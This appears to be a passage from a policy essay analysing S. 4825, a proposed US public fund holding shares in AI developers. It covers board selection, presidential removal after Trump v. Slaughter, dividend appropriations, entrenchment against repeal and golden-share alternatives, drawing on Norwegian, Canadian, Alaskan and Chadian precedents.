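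The United States once avoided this problem by letting a public fund hold only government debt. The Social Security Act of 1935 planned a large reserve from payroll taxes. According to the Hoover Institution, business groups and Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator who supported Social Security, feared that Washington would use the reserve to buy up industry. Many New Dealers also disliked having so much money under political control. Because of these objections, the reserve could hold only Treasury securities.

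Investing in Treasury bonds kept the government out of boardrooms, but it meant that the Treasury borrowed the savings and spent them. Critics said nothing was being saved. Within four years Congress had largely given up the reserve and moved to paying pensions out of current taxes. In 1939 it brought forward the first monthly pensions, added benefits for wives, widows and children, and postponed a tax increase. Many people wanted the money sooner, and the workers who would retire around 1980 were still in their twenties. A rule that protects companies from the government can therefore make the savings easier for the government to spend. Small stakes in many companies avoid both problems better than bonds do.

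### Who runs it

Canada's pension board shows how a government can separate itself from a fund's managers. The board's directors are chosen for their professional skill through an independent process, and they hire the managers and set investment policy and pay. The board's assets are legally separate from the government's. American pension funds with more politicians on their boards earned less, which is some evidence that this kind of separation improves returns.

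The commission in S. 4825 would be more political. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists of candidates for four of the seven seats, and the Speaker of the House for the other three. The minority party would have a right to be consulted on five of the seats, and at most four commissioners could belong to the same party. Only one commissioner would need experience managing a large fund. The other seats include one each for labour, AI expertise, privacy, and public safety or national security. All seven would start five-year terms at about the same time, so a single president could replace nearly everyone when the terms ended, which staggered terms would prevent.

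Nobody can become a commissioner within two years of working for a covered company, or work for one within five years of leaving the commission. A commissioner who serves a full term therefore spends at least 12 years away from the large AI companies. That should discourage people who see the job as a step towards a better-paid one, though it may also discourage the AI experts the commission needs. Commissioners and their spouses cannot hold AI shares either.

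But the commissioners would appoint representatives to company boards rather than sit on them themselves, and the bill sets no employment bans for these representatives or for the commission's staff. Unless some other ethics rule prevented it, a representative could leave a developer's board and immediately take a job at the company. The executive director, whose pay the bill caps at under $200,000 a year, could also leave the commission and go straight to work for a developer.

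The disclosure rules have a similar gap. The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, which is useful, although Norway's fund announces its votes five days before each meeting. The bill also requires a yearly report on what "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company has done there. But another clause bars anyone who sits on such a board from being a commissioner, so read literally, the report would cover nobody. A small amendment could fix this by making the report cover the representatives instead.

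S. 4825 would not require commissioners to record their meetings with developers. Norway has had reason to regret a lack of openness about similar contacts. In 2019 Yngve Slyngstad, who then ran the fund, attended a lavish seminar in Philadelphia hosted by Nicolai Tangen, a hedge fund manager, and flew home on a jet that Tangen had paid for. A few months later Norges Bank chose Tangen to succeed him. The public learned of the trip from a newspaper after the appointment, and Tangen took up the job only after agreeing to give up his stake in his hedge fund. Nobody showed that the trip had influenced the choice, but with a public log the question would have come up before he was appointed.

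An agency that collects money from an industry should not also police it. In the United States, the Minerals Management Service used to collect royalties from offshore oil companies and enforce drilling safety. In 2008 government investigators reported that staff in one of its royalty programmes had accepted gifts from the industry. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the Interior Department broke up the agency and gave royalty collection and safety inspections to separate offices. Sanders's commission would not regulate AI, which is a point in its favour. But it would sit inside the Treasury, which would set the price of unlisted shares and help decide which companies owed the levy.

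Norway tells its fund's managers to seek the highest return at an acceptable risk, and anyone can check the result. The commission would have five goals, only one of them financial solvency, so it would be hard to tell whether it had failed. If it pressed a developer to build in a swing state, it could justify this as worker welfare. The bill would also protect public directors from lawsuits when they put these goals ahead of the company's profits, though this might also let a director raise the alarm about a dangerous model, which ordinary company law makes difficult.

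### Whether the President could fire the commissioners

S. 4825 would allow the President to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Congress had used the same three grounds to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. President Trump dismissed the agency's two Democrats without accusing them of any of those failings. On 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced S. 4825, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the protection was unconstitutional. The majority held that the President must be free to remove officials who exercise executive power.

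Sanders's commission might escape the ruling. The majority relied on the trade commission's powers to write rules, judge cases and sue companies, and a commission that only voted shares would do none of these. The justices also accepted that some offices carry no executive power. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court voted five to four to uphold the same kind of protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Founders wanted to keep monetary policy free of political interference. That exception rests on the early national banks, which the federal government partly owned, so a lawyer might argue that a public shareholder belongs to the same tradition.

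The argument looks weak because the commission would use federal property to pursue national policy on safety, work and the environment, and a court could easily treat that as executing a law. An AI fund also has nothing to do with monetary policy.

If judges did strike out the clause, they would probably leave the rest of the act in force, as the Supreme Court has done with other agencies. The President could then fire commissioners because of how they voted, and would have great influence over half the votes in every large AI company, which the bill's supporters meant the clause to prevent.

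Congress has other ways to limit a president's control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority of votes, before a commission can act. If the AI commission needed five of its seven members in favour to vote its shares, the four members from the largest party would need at least one other vote. If the President fired the other three, the remaining four could not vote the shares until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

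The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can slow an agency or stop it. That is a serious problem for a regulator, because dangerous products would stay on sale in the meantime. It matters less for a shareholder, since the companies would carry on without the public's votes, as they do now. The rule would not help if the Senate confirmed whoever the President sent, but it would at least require a public vote after a dismissal that might otherwise pass quietly.

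### Money going out

Alaska protects its fund in its constitution but its dividend only in an ordinary law. In 2016, oil prices had fallen and the state had a deficit of several billion dollars, so Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividends. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former senators sued, arguing that the law already committed the money. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017, holding that the state constitution requires the legislature to approve the dividend every year like other spending and allows the governor to veto it.

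The dividend formula is still in the law, but legislators no longer follow it. They set the amount in each year's budget fight, which is partly why it varies so much. The constitution has kept the principal intact through two oil crashes.

Voters who receive a dividend have a reason to object when politicians spend the money on something else, so supporters of dividends hope these voters will defend the fund. But they have much less reason to object when politicians overspend the fund on dividends, since the cost falls on people who are too young to vote or not yet born. Alaskans defended the dividend. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full payments and compensation for the cuts. As governor, Dunleavy proposed taking more than the usual 5 percent from the fund to pay for larger dividends, and the legislature refused.

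Alberta's fund, unlike Alaska's, pays no dividend, and few voters noticed when the deposits stopped. In 2006 the province sent every resident C$400, at a cost of about C$1.4 billion, but the money came from a budget surplus and did nothing to interest people in the savings. The best arrangement would probably combine Alaska's dividend with a limit on withdrawals that is harder to change than the dividend.

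The payments in S. 4825 would be less secure than Alaska's were before the veto. The bill says that 5 percent of the fund's value is "authorized to be appropriated" each year. In American budget law, this means Congress must pass a separate act to release the money, and it could release less or nothing. It could also divide the money between cheques and public services however it liked. If it spent $100 billion from the fund on health care and cut the ordinary health budget by the same amount, patients would gain nothing and Congress would have $100 billion for something else.

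The bill does forbid one use of the fund's money, which is rescuing an AI company from insolvency. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want a public stake partly as insurance in case they never become profitable, and the clause would stop them from drawing on the fund. Congress could still rescue them with ordinary tax money or borrowing, and it would have a stronger motive to do so because half of the value it saved would belong to the public. A smaller public stake would be a better safeguard against bailouts because it would weaken that motive.

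### Changing the rules

These safeguards are useless if the government can repeal them whenever they get in the way. Chad's oil law had more outside protection than most. Chad passed it in 1999 to win World Bank support for a $3.7 billion oil project. The law set aside 10 percent of royalties and dividends for a Future Generations Fund and 5 percent of royalties for the oil region, and directed most of the rest to health, schools and other priorities. Oil companies paid into a London account that the Bank could freeze, and a committee that included members of civil society reviewed the spending.

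Chad's oil began to flow in late 2003, sooner and at much higher prices than planned. On 29 December 2005, after failing to get the World Bank's consent, the government changed the law on its own. It abolished the fund for later generations, took the $36 million saved in it (GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*), and made military spending a priority. The Bank froze the London account and suspended loans of about $124 million (Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006)). In a July 2006 compromise, Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its whole budget on priority sectors, but it missed the target by a wide margin. In 2008 the Bank persuaded Chad to repay its loans, and the arrangement ended.

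The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009) blames the failure mainly on the government's lack of commitment. It attributes the Bank's loss of influence to the growth in government revenue, which rose from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, nearly 90 percent of it from oil. The $65.7 million that Chad repaid was about twelve days' revenue at the 2008 level. The report credits the Bank with getting more money to the priority sectors than they would have received otherwise.

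An outside guardian can restrain a government only while the government needs it, and a successful windfall removes that need. A company that donated a stake to the fund could act as an outside guardian by attaching conditions to the gift and taking the shares back if politicians broke them. But the company could then use that power to threaten the government, which would be a worse problem than politicians breaking the conditions.

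The constitutional protection for Alaska's fund has lasted since 1976 because changing the constitution takes two thirds of each house and then a majority of voters. In Canada, the federal government can change the pension board's governing law only if at least two thirds of the provinces, with two thirds of the population, agree. Ontario has nearly two fifths of Canadians, so it can block a change by itself. A federal government that wants money quickly has to persuade provinces that would gain nothing from letting it draw on the fund. The arrangement works because the provinces share responsibility for the pension system and have their own reasons to protect it.

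Norway has no such lock. Its 3 percent guideline is not a law, and parliament could drop it by an ordinary vote. It has survived for 25 years because the main parties agree on it and because the fund has grown fast enough to make it easy to follow. So a lock isn't essential, but a country would be unwise to count on Norway's level of political agreement, which the United States doesn't have.

One Congress cannot stop the next from repealing its laws. Most changes need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, but a special budget procedure allows a simple majority to change taxes and spending, and S. 4825 would put its fund in the tax code. A constitutional amendment would bind later Congresses, but 38 states would have to ratify it. Congress could imitate Canada by giving each state legal ownership of part of the fund, under an agreement that could be changed only with the approval of Congress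 and most of the states. Nobody knows whether the courts would enforce that agreement against a later Congress, but the governors would at least object to an attempt to break it.

Personal accounts would be safer still, since the government generally has to pay compensation when it takes private property. But they would protect only people who have accounts, and someone born in 2080 cannot have one yet. A fund for later generations therefore has to remain common property, which politicians can reach more easily.

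### Three designs compared

The design closest to Norway's is a cash levy paid into a diversified fund. The table assumes such a fund copied Canada's board and grew to $700 billion, with a quarter of its money in AI-related shares. For the donation, it assumes every company covered by S. 4825 gave 5 percent.

| | S. 4825 | Voluntary share donation | Cash levy and diversified fund |
|---|---|---|---|
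| Who sets the inflow | Congress, at half of all shares | Companies and the White House | Congress, as a tax rate |
| Where companies would lobby | Which businesses count | The size and terms of the gift | The rate and the deductions |
| Control over developers | Up to half the board | Depends on the terms; small at 5% | Almost none |
| Yearly cost per person of a rule that cuts AI shares by 10% | $100 | $10 | $3 |
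| Who chooses the managers | The President, from lists by leaders of Congress | Not decided | An independent process that selects for skill |
| Income in the first years | Company dividends only | Dividends, or sales if allowed | Mostly tax from chip makers |
| Protection against repeal | None | Only the terms of the gift | None unless Congress adds it |

The $3 leaves out the tax the government would lose if the rule also cut AI profits. The government would lose some tax under all three designs, because all of these companies owe ordinary corporation tax, but it would lose somewhat more with an extra levy.

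### Control or independence

Voting shares let the public overrule a developer, but a government that keeps them still has a financial interest in the developer's success. If it sells them, it can regulate more freely but has to rely on regulation alone. No rule about boards or disclosure removes this tradeoff. For example, S. 4825 forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate rival companies, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every public director has the same mandated goals.

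Lawmakers could separate voting power from financial ownership. Several European governments kept a "golden share" when they privatised companies, which carried a veto over certain decisions and almost no income. A golden share in each AI developer could let the government block the release of a model that had failed a safety test. The government would lose nothing on that share if the company's value then fell. The fund could hold ordinary investments without votes.

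The U.S. Steel case shows the risk. In 2025 the Trump administration used the federal government's golden share to stop the company from ending steel processing at its Granite City plant. A veto limited to listed safety decisions, with a right of appeal to the courts, would be harder to abuse. But it would have much the same effect as a licensing law, which Congress could pass without the government owning a stake.

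In an essay on Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier propose another route to public influence. Governments would build and run their own AI models, which private companies would have to match to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on properly licensed data, using existing public supercomputers. They concede that it does not seriously compete with the leading models on performance, so for now it puts little pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic. A better public model would put more pressure on those companies, but the government would still gain no stake in their profits.

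A compromise would be to keep the votes while the public most needs them and then sell the shares. The American record on temporary ownership is mixed. The Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013, four and a half years after the rescue, at a loss of more than $10 billion. In September 2008 it took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which officials described as a time-out, but seventeen years later the government still controlled both. The administration found owning GM embarrassing and wanted to sell, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became very profitable, and for several years the Treasury took nearly all of their profits.

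A profitable AI company would be more like Fannie Mae than GM, so Congress would have to write an automatic sale of the shares into the original law. Keeping them longer would then take a new vote.
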